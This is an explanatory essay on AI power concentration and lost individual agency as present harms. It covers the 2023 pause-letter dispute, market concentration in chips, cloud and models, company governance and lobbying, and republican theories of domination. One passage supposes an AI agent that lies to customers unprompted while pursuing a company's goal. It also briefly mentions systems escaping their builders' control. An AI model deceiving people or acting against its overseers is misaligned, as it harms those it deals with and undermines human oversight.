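# Power concentration and loss of individual agency as present-day AI harms

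## The dispute over which AI harms matter now

Many critics of artificial intelligence (AI) think its gravest harms are already here. They say a few companies control technology that everyone else relies on, and that ordinary people are losing agency, the ability to form their own judgments and aims, act on them and affect what happens. Other critics, including some who run those companies, worry more about what AI may do later. They warn of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions. The extreme case is existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. The two groups have argued publicly since 2023 about which harms deserve attention first.

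### The exchange of spring 2023

The argument reached a wide audience with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The pause would not have affected AI research in general or products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter, dated 22 March, eventually drew 31,810 signatures.

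In the letter's best-known passage, the signatories asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. They added that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

The first work in the letter's references is a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They welcomed a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but rejected the rest of its framing. They wrote that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They named three: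 worker exploitation and "massive data theft" for the profit of a handful of entities; an explosion of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and endangers the information people rely on; and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people", which worsens inequality. The people they said should have a say included migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists and gig workers. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four listed authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

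Their charge is mostly fair but overstated. The letter doesn't mention the people who label and filter data, or the ownership of the material that models learn from. But the institute did raise the problem of propaganda and ask for liability when AI causes harm. It also objected to concentrated power in its line about unelected tech leaders, though it didn't develop the point.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit based in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories that day at more than 350. The statement doesn't mention harms AI was already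 causing, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called action on them crucial. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and "disempowerment" as immediate risks.

### How far AI has spread since

Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years before (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, 2026). Many more encounter AI in search results, where 77% see AI summaries at least sometimes, Pew reported in December (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026). Yet only 16% expect AI to benefit society, according to the TechSpot article, and young adults are the most likely to think it will be bad for society and for them personally (McClain, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026).

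An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment, so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. The company that owns a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access, which it can also withdraw.

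### Four claims, and the people who make them

Four claims recur in the argument that AI's worst harms are already happening. The first is that power is concentrated in a few people or organisations who control AI resources and decisions that many others depend on, and that those others have little means of holding them to account. The second is that people are losing the freedom to choose, because employers, public bodies and software makers build AI into things that are hard to avoid, and because its decisions are hard to contest. The third comes from creators, who say that companies trained models on their books, pictures and recordings without permission, and that they have lost control over what happens to their work. The fourth is that people and institutions that hand tasks to automated systems may lose the skill, and eventually the confidence, to manage without them.

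The people who make these claims have little else in common. Gebru and her co-authors blame the profit motive and say the harm falls on those who already have the least power. Others focus on the market and want stricter limits on corporate power. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a Schneier on Security essay from the same year as the letters, urges governments to "double down" on rules that already restrain large companies and to fund a public alternative to corporate AI. In August 2026 Pope Leo XIV told Catholic legislators that algorithms are creating a new "form of domination" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin likens technology magnates to the barons who faced King John at Runnymede. Kotkin has no sympathy for the left and complains that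 most of the industry's employees vote for it.

Some of these groups have now endorsed the same text. In March 2026 a coalition that included progressives, unions, faith groups and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, announced a joint set of principles, Dawn reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out the 33 principles. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Bengio and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed it.

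The 2023 pause letter mentioned concentrated power only in passing, but it is now one of the declaration's five themes, with principles against AI monopolies and bailouts for AI companies. Another principle is that AI systems should "empower, rather than enfeeble their users". The declaration would also prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. None of the 33 principles mentions copyright or payment for artists, even though the actors signed the declaration.

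### Three distinctions that the debate runs together

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn and colleagues, 2023) separates three questions about AI harms: whether they are present or future, moderate or extreme, and caused by people or by AI itself. An answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. The paper therefore rejects the caricature of this dispute in which one camp cares about present, moderate harms caused by people and the other about future, extreme harms caused by AI itself.

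Thorburn and colleagues object to the labels "short term" and "long term" for AI harms, since bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while systems that escape control might do serious damage within a decade. Job loss has been described as both a future and a present harm. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter raised it as a question about where society was heading, while Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* argued around the same time that AI was already reducing the need for certain occupations. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Techdirt quoted, called the letter's worries "valid long-term concerns" but accused others of using them to divert attention from present harms.

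Concentrated power can be a moderate or an extreme harm. In its moderate form, a market has too few sellers, but a competition authority can still break them up. In its extreme form, nobody can undo it. The declaration includes one principle against monopolies that stifle innovation and another against any development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Judging severity by scale can also mislead. Techdirt's example of a harm already happening is software that lengthens criminal sentences based on inputs that outsiders cannot see. That harm is moderate compared with human extinction, but it is unlikely to seem moderate to the prisoner.

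AI harms also differ in who causes them. If a terrorist used a model to design a weapon, the harm would be extreme, but a person would have caused it. At the other end is a system that acts against the wishes of everyone who builds and runs it. AI agents fall in between. If a company tells an agent to win back lost customers and the agent lies to them without being told to, the company chose the goal and gave the agent its access, but the lie came from the model. Gebru and her co-authors take a firm view of such cases: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Someone who fully agrees may still need to know whether the next agent will lie too. Some of the bad feeling between the two groups comes from this difference, because people asking who should answer for a harm and people asking how a system will behave can each think the others are avoiding the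 subject.

### What the speakers disagree about

Thorburn and colleagues thought the main real difference between the groups was how likely they considered uncontrollable AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that leans toward science and technology. They used language models to break each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and value judgments. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196.

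The researchers next paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk, jobs and human relationships. Critics of the extinction debate say people should be discussing jobs and relationships instead. For each pair with incompatible conclusions, the researchers used models to look for "root" disagreements, which are those that don't depend on any other disagreement. The table shows the share of root disagreements of each kind. The figure in brackets is the share expected if people disagreed about things in proportion to how often they brought them up.

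| Topic | Opposed pairs that really conflict | Roots about causes | Roots about forecasts | Roots about current facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82.0% | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) |
| Jobs | 36.9% | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| Human relationships | 25.7% | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |

The guests seldom disagreed about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs. Dalio expects the gains to go mostly to a few people and the damage to persist without deliberate policy, but Altman does not.

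Disagreements about AI and relationships seem unusually likely to involve value judgments. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda reports that conversational AI makes people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure, though he does not dispute her measurements. Value judgments made up 33.4% of disagreements on this topic, against an expected 25.6%, but the sample was small (36 optimistic conclusions and 29 pessimistic ones) and the gap may be due to chance. The finding that people disagree about causes and forecasts on existential risk is better supported, and a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion reached the same conclusion.

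All of this comes from guests on one podcast, who probably include few of the data workers and gig workers whom Gebru and her co-authors wanted in the conversation. Koçak and colleagues also did not single out any of the four claims for this comparison. Still, the pattern suggests what kind of evidence could change people's views on each claim. Whether automation erodes skill and whether a few companies can keep their lead are largely questions about causes, so measurement can narrow the disagreement. Better data will settle less about whether a choice counts as free when refusing has bad consequences, or whether training a model on a novel counts as taking it, because those questions depend more on definitions and values.

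## Concentration of power in the AI industry

The claim about concentrated power is the easiest of the four to check against published figures. Critics need evidence of how few companies control the industry and how much everyone else depends on what those companies have.

### The critics' argument

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017, has set out the argument at greatest length. "There is no AI without Big Tech", its researchers wrote in *2023 Landscape*. By Big Tech they meant roughly Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, updated the case for the same institute. Together the two reports rest on four premises:

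1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs advanced chips, data centres, data, capital and a route to customers, all of which are scarce.
2. A few firms hold most of them.
3. Holding them lets those firms set the terms on which everyone else builds or uses AI.
4. Those terms serve the firms, often at other people's expense.

A large 100-megawatt data centre requires up to $1.4 billion in up-front investment, according to Brennan and colleagues. They estimate that big technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres and related infrastructure in 2024, and four of those companies expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025.

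There is more disagreement about why AI costs so much. Since about 2012, researchers have improved models largely by giving existing algorithms more data and computing power. Brennan and colleagues think it "no coincidence" that this approach suits companies that already own the data and the computers. If they are right, a different research programme might have produced a less concentrated industry. But if scale is simply what works, anyone who wants a leading model has to pay the same costs. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, matched a recent OpenAI model with far less computing power. Brennan and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's gains still depended on scale and that progress at the frontier remains extremely expensive, which points toward the second explanation.

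As an example of firms setting terms, the 2023 report cites Microsoft, which supplies Bing search data to other companies and threatened to restrict it for customers developing potential competitors to GPT-4. Brennan and colleagues use electricity to show who pays. Utilities offer data centres special rates and may then charge other customers more to make up the difference. In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy proposed fuel charges that could add as much as ten dollars a month to the average household bill, including for people who never use AI.

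Brennan and colleagues also argue that the big cloud companies win whatever happens to the price of computing. If computing stays scarce, they control the supply, and if it gets cheap, their costs fall and people use more of it. This may be true, but then no change in prices could count against the theory. A better test is whether the same companies keep their share of the market.

### How to measure concentration

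Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Suppose seven companies have shares of 30, 25, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent:

30² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² + 5² + 5² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 2,100

The index runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so in the example the biggest company makes 30% of sales but contributes 43% of the index.

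The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, the department's *Guideline 1* treats an increase of more than 100 points from a merger as significant. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, so a merger of the 20% and 10% firms above would add 400 points. These thresholds date from 2023, and both federal competition agencies kept them after the change of administration in 2025, according to *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Vedder.

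A high index is legal, but officials use the thresholds to decide which mergers to examine. Technology companies have found ways to grow without merging. Brennan and colleagues describe "acqui-hires", in which a large firm hires a startup's staff without buying the company.

### Chips

AI developers train and run models on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia still had about 90% of the accelerator market in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's rivals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A 90% share alone adds 8,100 points, so the index for this market is at least about that high.

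Nvidia's share is lower when measured by total AI computing power instead of sales. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of data from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at just over 60%, with Google's and Amazon's chips providing most of the rest. The gap probably arises because Google and Amazon long kept their chips for their own data centres, so those chips didn't count as sales. Even a 60% share implies an index of at least 3,600, twice the threshold.

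Nvidia charges around $30,000 for a top accelerator. Huxiu reported that Nvidia's profit margin is 75%, about 20 points above its nearest competitor's. One would expect such a margin from a company whose customers have few alternatives, though a better product could also explain part of it.

Nvidia's customers are trying to rely on it less. OpenAI is developing a chip with the manufacturer Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for other companies' chips. Google and Amazon have started selling their own chips to outside customers, and about 150 companies are working on AI chips. Many of them focus on inference, the running of finished models, where they hope Nvidia is weaker. So far it doesn't seem to be, and Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described its dominance as spreading from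 training into inference. In China, however, domestic chips now have more than half of the market, although Nvidia still leads there in training frontier models, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google gets about three quarters of its AI computing power from its own chips, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. However, Huxiu reported that Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia products. For Google, that is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate unless its own chips cost far less than Nvidia's.

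Cloud companies have been building data centres faster than chipmakers can fill them, so Nvidia's decisions about whom to supply affect who can expand. Nvidia has also invested in one of its customers, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

### Cloud computing

Most AI developers rent the computers they use. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of cloud infrastructure providers' market shares in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier.

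| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | 2026 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve smaller companies | | about 1% each | 12 |
| Total | | about 90% | 1,358 |

The remaining 10% belongs to companies too small to add more than a few points to the index. The index is therefore about 1,360, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. A merger of Microsoft and Google would add 608 points and raise it above that threshold.

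Amazon lost three points of market share in a year and Google gained three, so the leaders clearly compete with one another. But the top three's combined share barely changed, from 62% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. Newcomers such as SpaceX and Anthropic have made Synergy's list for the first time but have taken little share from the top three as a group. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

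These figures cover every kind of cloud service. Ownership of AI chips is a closer measure of who controls AI computing, and it is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres.) Google alone has about a quarter. The five companies together add at least about 1,150 to the index, which assumes the other four have equal shares, and at most about 1,700, since none of them is bigger than Google. AI computing is therefore probably at least moderately concentrated, and becoming more so.

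The index also treats every company as independent, though many are not. It counts CoreWeave as a competitor to Microsoft, but Brennan and colleagues note that when CoreWeave prepared to go public, its own documents showed heavy debts and almost complete dependence on large technology companies such as Microsoft. Anthropic is listed separately in the table even though Amazon and Google have both invested in it.

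### Models

Market shares are less meaningful for AI models than for chips or cloud services, because no common unit covers a chatbot's monthly users, paid requests from software developers and copies of an open-weight model on private servers. Still, Brennan and colleagues counted only six serious contenders in 2025: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic began as independent startups, and both took money from cloud companies. In deals like these, the investor supplies cash or cheap computing, and the developer commits to spend heavily on the investor's servers. The investor gets the money back as cloud revenue and may also get a stake in the company or a share of its income. Technology giants made two thirds of investments in generative AI startups in 2023, more than venture capital firms did, according to Brennan and colleagues.

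Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was the most elaborate. By mid-2025 OpenAI could buy computing elsewhere, but other companies could connect their software to its models only through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and took 20% of its revenue. Microsoft could also, in effect, have blocked OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In return, OpenAI's board had the right to cut Microsoft off from its most advanced technology. In October 2025 the two companies announced that the conversion would go ahead, with Microsoft holding about 27% of the for-profit company.

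Brennan and colleagues fairly call the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI "mutual dependence", which complicates their broader argument. Microsoft got a large stake in its supplier, but OpenAI had enough bargaining power to get out of an exclusive contract and adopt a corporate form that Microsoft, its largest backer, could have refused.

### Distribution

Large companies have an advantage in getting their AI models to people because hundreds of millions already use their products. Google has put its Gemini models into its search engine, which is one reason many Americans now see AI summaries. In 2024, a US court ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, with nearly 90% of American queries in 2020. Microsoft adds its Copilot assistant to office software that businesses already pay for, Apple can build small models into its phones, and Meta can use AI to write and target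 advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

The stock market's reaction to DeepSeek suggests that investors value control of the products through which AI reaches users. Nvidia lost nearly 17% in a day, because cheaper models might need fewer chips. Amazon, Meta and Apple rose, because cheaper models would make it less expensive to add AI to their existing products. Startups value this control too. OpenAI expressed interest in buying Google's Chrome browser when the US government asked a court to order its sale, though the court let Google keep it.

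Google shows how the layers reinforce each other. It designs chips, trains Gemini on them in its own data centres, and builds Gemini into its search engine. It also earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, by investing in it and selling it computing power. A company that entered only one of these markets would have to buy what it lacked from Google or a company in a similar position.

Still, a company can attract users without an existing customer base. OpenAI had no search engine, phone or office software when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. It and its rivals soon had hundreds of millions of users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Personal agents that shop and book for users may shift the advantage again, toward the companies that make them.

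### Who controls the companies

A market can be concentrated while control of the companies in it is spread widely, and the reverse is also possible. The HHI measures how sales are divided between firms, not how many people inside a firm make the decisions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune described its unusual structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a joint company carries 50.1% of the vote, so ordinary shareholders have almost no say, however many shares they buy. The founders would keep that vote even after giving away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do. Their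 control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Nvidia is close to the opposite case. Each share carries one vote, and Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, owns less than 5% of the shares. Shareholders could replace the board if enough of them agreed. Yet Nvidia dominates its market far more than Anthropic dominates its own.

Which arrangement is more worrying depends on what one fears. A business that dislikes Anthropic's prices can buy from OpenAI or Google, but one that dislikes Nvidia's has few alternatives. People who worry that a few individuals will decide how very capable AI systems behave have more reason to examine Anthropic's voting rules than its market share. The company can reply that its trust exists to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety. The trust is a real safeguard against that pressure, but it also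 moves decisions from shareholders to trustees and founders, whom the public does not choose. Whether such unaccountable power is harmful even when its holders behave well is a separate question, which philosophers discuss under the name "domination".

### Lobbying and government reliance

AI companies also try to influence regulation. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta, a much larger company with many other interests, reported spending about $24 million in 2024.

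Smaller sums may be enough to gain influence in state politics. In January 2025 a bipartisan group of Virginia lawmakers introduced several bills on data centres, covering oversight, transparency, sustainability and who pays for new power supplies. A political action committee connected to the industry's Data Center Coalition gave over $100,000 to state lawmakers, according to Brennan and colleagues. All but one of the bills failed. The one that passed would only have allowed assessments of a data centre's effect on water and farmland, and the governor vetoed it. This doesn't prove that the donations caused the bills to fail, since Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else and some lawmakers presumably wanted to keep the investment.

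At least 32 American states also offer tax breaks to attract data centres. Indiana exempts them from its 7% sales tax on electricity for up to 50 years, which would cost the state more than $1.7 billion for a single 1,000-megawatt site. Amazon alone has received over $6 billion in such subsidies nationwide. However, the Microsoft executive who chooses its sites told the *New York Times* that he couldn't think of one the company had picked because of tax incentives. Brennan and colleagues conclude that states have more bargaining power than they use. If so, companies have some of their power over governments because governments wrongly believe they have to offer subsidies.

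Public agencies can depend on a big technology company through their vendors, without signing a contract with it. California awarded nearly $236 million in contracts to five vendors, including the consultancy Deloitte, to overhaul its unemployment system. Deloitte has a partnership with Google's cloud business. Palantir, a surveillance and data company that sells to police forces, runs on Amazon's cloud. Every business also depends on an electricity company, but Brennan and colleagues argue that cloud services are much harder to leave. They add that a vendor already tied to Google's cloud will find it easiest to adopt Google's AI as well.

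AI companies can also present themselves as strategic assets. In 2023 the AI Now Institute warned that talk of a race with China was turning the dominance of a few firms into a national goal. American officials do not always support what the industry wants. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. The companies wanted the exemptions so they could agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Such an agreement might make AI safer, but it might also protect the companies that sign it.

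### Evidence against the critics

No single company dominates frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overtake one another every few months, and others are close enough to put pressure on them. The AI Now Institute expected otherwise in 2023, when it called AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that mostly competed to be bought. That prediction fits Inflection AI, whose chief executive left to run Microsoft's AI division, but not Anthropic, which is selling shares to the public and now appears in the cloud rankings beside its own investors.

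Prices have also fallen steeply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* calculated that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The newest models cost much more to use, and some companies were selling at a loss, so low prices may not last. Even so, monopolists seldom cut prices this fast. Brennan and colleagues accept that models are becoming a commodity, which makes it harder to argue that the owner of the best model can dictate terms.

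The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed ones. For many tasks that gap hardly matters, and a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its maker raises prices or goes out of business. This limits what American companies can charge for anything but their newest models. The limit depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, which they are free to stop doing.

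Critics reply that all these rivals rent the same chips and clouds. Many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, "depend almost entirely" on the five hyperscalers for computing, according to Epoch AI. When Microsoft's customers switch to a cheaper model, they often run it on Microsoft's servers. Brennan and colleagues add that efficiency won't shrink the cloud companies' business, because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The 55% growth in cloud spending in a year of improving models is consistent with this, but fits less well with their claim that AI is a bubble with no profitable uses in sight.

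The reply is strongest for American companies, because Chinese developers can increasingly turn to domestic chips. Chinese firms still own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, however, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The leading labs also left much of the clouds' computing power for smaller companies. Epoch tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half, though it expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to grow quickly. Both labs also reportedly want data centres or chips of their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Buying them would free Anthropic from some rental contracts, but Google is also one of its investors and competitors.

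Anyone who replies that power lies with the cloud companies must also concede that competition between models is real, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are more of a worry than OpenAI or Anthropic. The cloud companies have a different kind of power. They can raise prices or refuse a customer, but the customer can move an open-weight model to another host, at some cost. The owner of a closed model can change how it behaves, or withdraw it, for everyone who uses it.

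## Whether unaccountable power harms people before it is misused

A few companies control chips, cloud services and models that many others need. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, think that unaccountable power makes people less free even while nobody misuses it. This is the best-developed reply to a sceptic who says that concentration is only a risk of harm, rather than a present harm, if those companies treat most people decently.

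### The kind master

A kind master may leave his slave alone even though the law lets him whip the slave for any reason or none. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave has plenty of it, and he gains more as he gets better at reading his master's moods and staying in favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* says many people find both conclusions hard to accept, and it quotes Frederick Douglass, a former slave: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Republican philosophers infer that freedom depends on what the master could do, even if he never does it.

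In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) calls the slave's condition domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other has no control over that power. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire someone for speaking about politics but lets them speak at election time, so the employee speaks only with the employer's permission.

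Pettit doesn't treat every such power as a serious wrong. He cares most about power over the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving home and making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection, even if it isn't perfect, when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. The law provides most of this security, but social norms and the prospect of disgrace can also restrain the powerful. A person can lack freedom in this sense without knowing it until afterwards, but whoever holds the power has to know about it, because people can't use an ability at will if they don't know they have it.

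Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to control power. Some think it is enough for power to be constrained by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Others think the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates the second view with an example in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If Bob refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her choice, but he doesn't dominate her, because he does so on her terms.

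### From the master to the AI company

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Uncontrolled power over a person's important choices makes that person less free, whether or not anyone uses it.
2. AI companies have such power over many users, workers and suppliers.
3. To make people less free in this way is to wrong them.

If all three are true, these companies are already wronging people, and concentration of power is a present harm.

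The second premise is most convincing where a company can cut off someone's income. A courier may get all her work through one app, and a small software firm may have built its only product on one closed model that its owner can change or withdraw overnight. Microsoft went beyond merely having power when it threatened to restrict its search data, because Pettit counts a credible threat as interference.

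The premise is much weaker for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals and could switch to another in minutes. Republican theorists generally accept that markets need not involve domination. They worry about people who can meet their basic needs only by submitting to an employer or relying on charity. Market share is therefore a poor guide to domination, because a company's power over a customer depends largely on whether that customer can leave or do without the product.

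In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) describes a kind of power that the example of the master leaves out. His "algorithmic city" is the network of relationships that algorithms mediate (Lazar 2024, an earlier version of the work). A search engine, for instance, stands between readers and publishers, and a hiring site between applicants and employers. A government mostly influences behaviour through rewards and punishments, but the designer of a platform can also decide which actions are possible. To stop people contacting strangers, for example, the designer can leave out the button instead of fining them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes Lazar's conclusion that never before have "so many people been subject to so much private authority".

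Lazar regards this as a form of government and asks what could justify it, which leaves open that something might. Jørgensen (2023) argues in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* that if designing these systems is governing, people should judge how a company makes its decisions as well as what it aims to achieve. A platform with good results could still be faulted for how it makes decisions.

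The philosopher Niko Kolodny's account is less useful to critics of AI companies. He thinks the deeper complaint is about being someone's inferior. As Pettit summarises him, a person can be inferior only to another individual in a real relationship, because ranking a person below a collective body makes no sense. On this view, a courier could be the inferior of her manager, but not of the company whose software closes her account. Pettit allows that a collective body can dominate people, so critics of corporations need his account or something like it.

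### Whether a small chance of interference matters

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend negative liberty, the view that freedom is the absence of obstacles. They agree that slavery makes people unfree, but their explanation does not depend on the claim that unused power by itself makes people unfree.

Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures freedom by the combinations of options that a person can take together. A slave may be able to disobey his master and may be able to visit a friend tomorrow. If the master would lock him up for disobeying, he can't do both, so he has lost that combination even if he never disobeys. On this view, the likelihood of interference affects how much freedom someone has. Kramer then imagines a recluse who is strong enough to mistreat all his neighbours but firmly unwilling to do so. There is almost no chance that he will interfere,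 and nobody changes their behaviour to please him. Republicans apparently must say that the recluse has severely reduced his neighbours' freedom, which Kramer thinks is absurd.

Suppose the company behind the courier's app has a 1% chance each year of closing her account and ending her livelihood. Her chance of keeping the account is about 90% over ten years (0.99¹⁰) and 74% over a thirty-year career, so she is further from the recluse's position than the yearly risk makes it sound. If a million couriers faced the same risk, the company would cut off about 10,000 of them a year.

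The average may also hide a difference that matters to her. Perhaps couriers who keep quiet face a 1% risk of losing their accounts, while those who criticise the company in public face a 20% risk. She then has only an 80% chance of being able to criticise the company and still work there next year. Kramer can count this as a loss of freedom even if she never criticises the company. If every courier keeps quiet, the company will close 1% of accounts and appear to have an excellent record.

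The two sides mainly disagree about where the 1% comes from. It is the probability that the company will want to cut her off, multiplied by the probability that it will succeed if it wants to.

| | Chance the company wants to | Chance it succeeds if it wants to | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier with no right of appeal | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Courier with an independent appeal body | 10% | 10% | 1% |

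If the two couriers differ in nothing else, Carter and Kramer have no reason to call either one freer, but Pettit does. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) deny that republicans ignore probability. They say republicans want protection to be as likely as possible in each situation where the powerful party would like to interfere, however unlikely that situation is. The courier who cannot appeal has no such protection. She is safe only while the company does not want to remove her, so she has a reason to please it.

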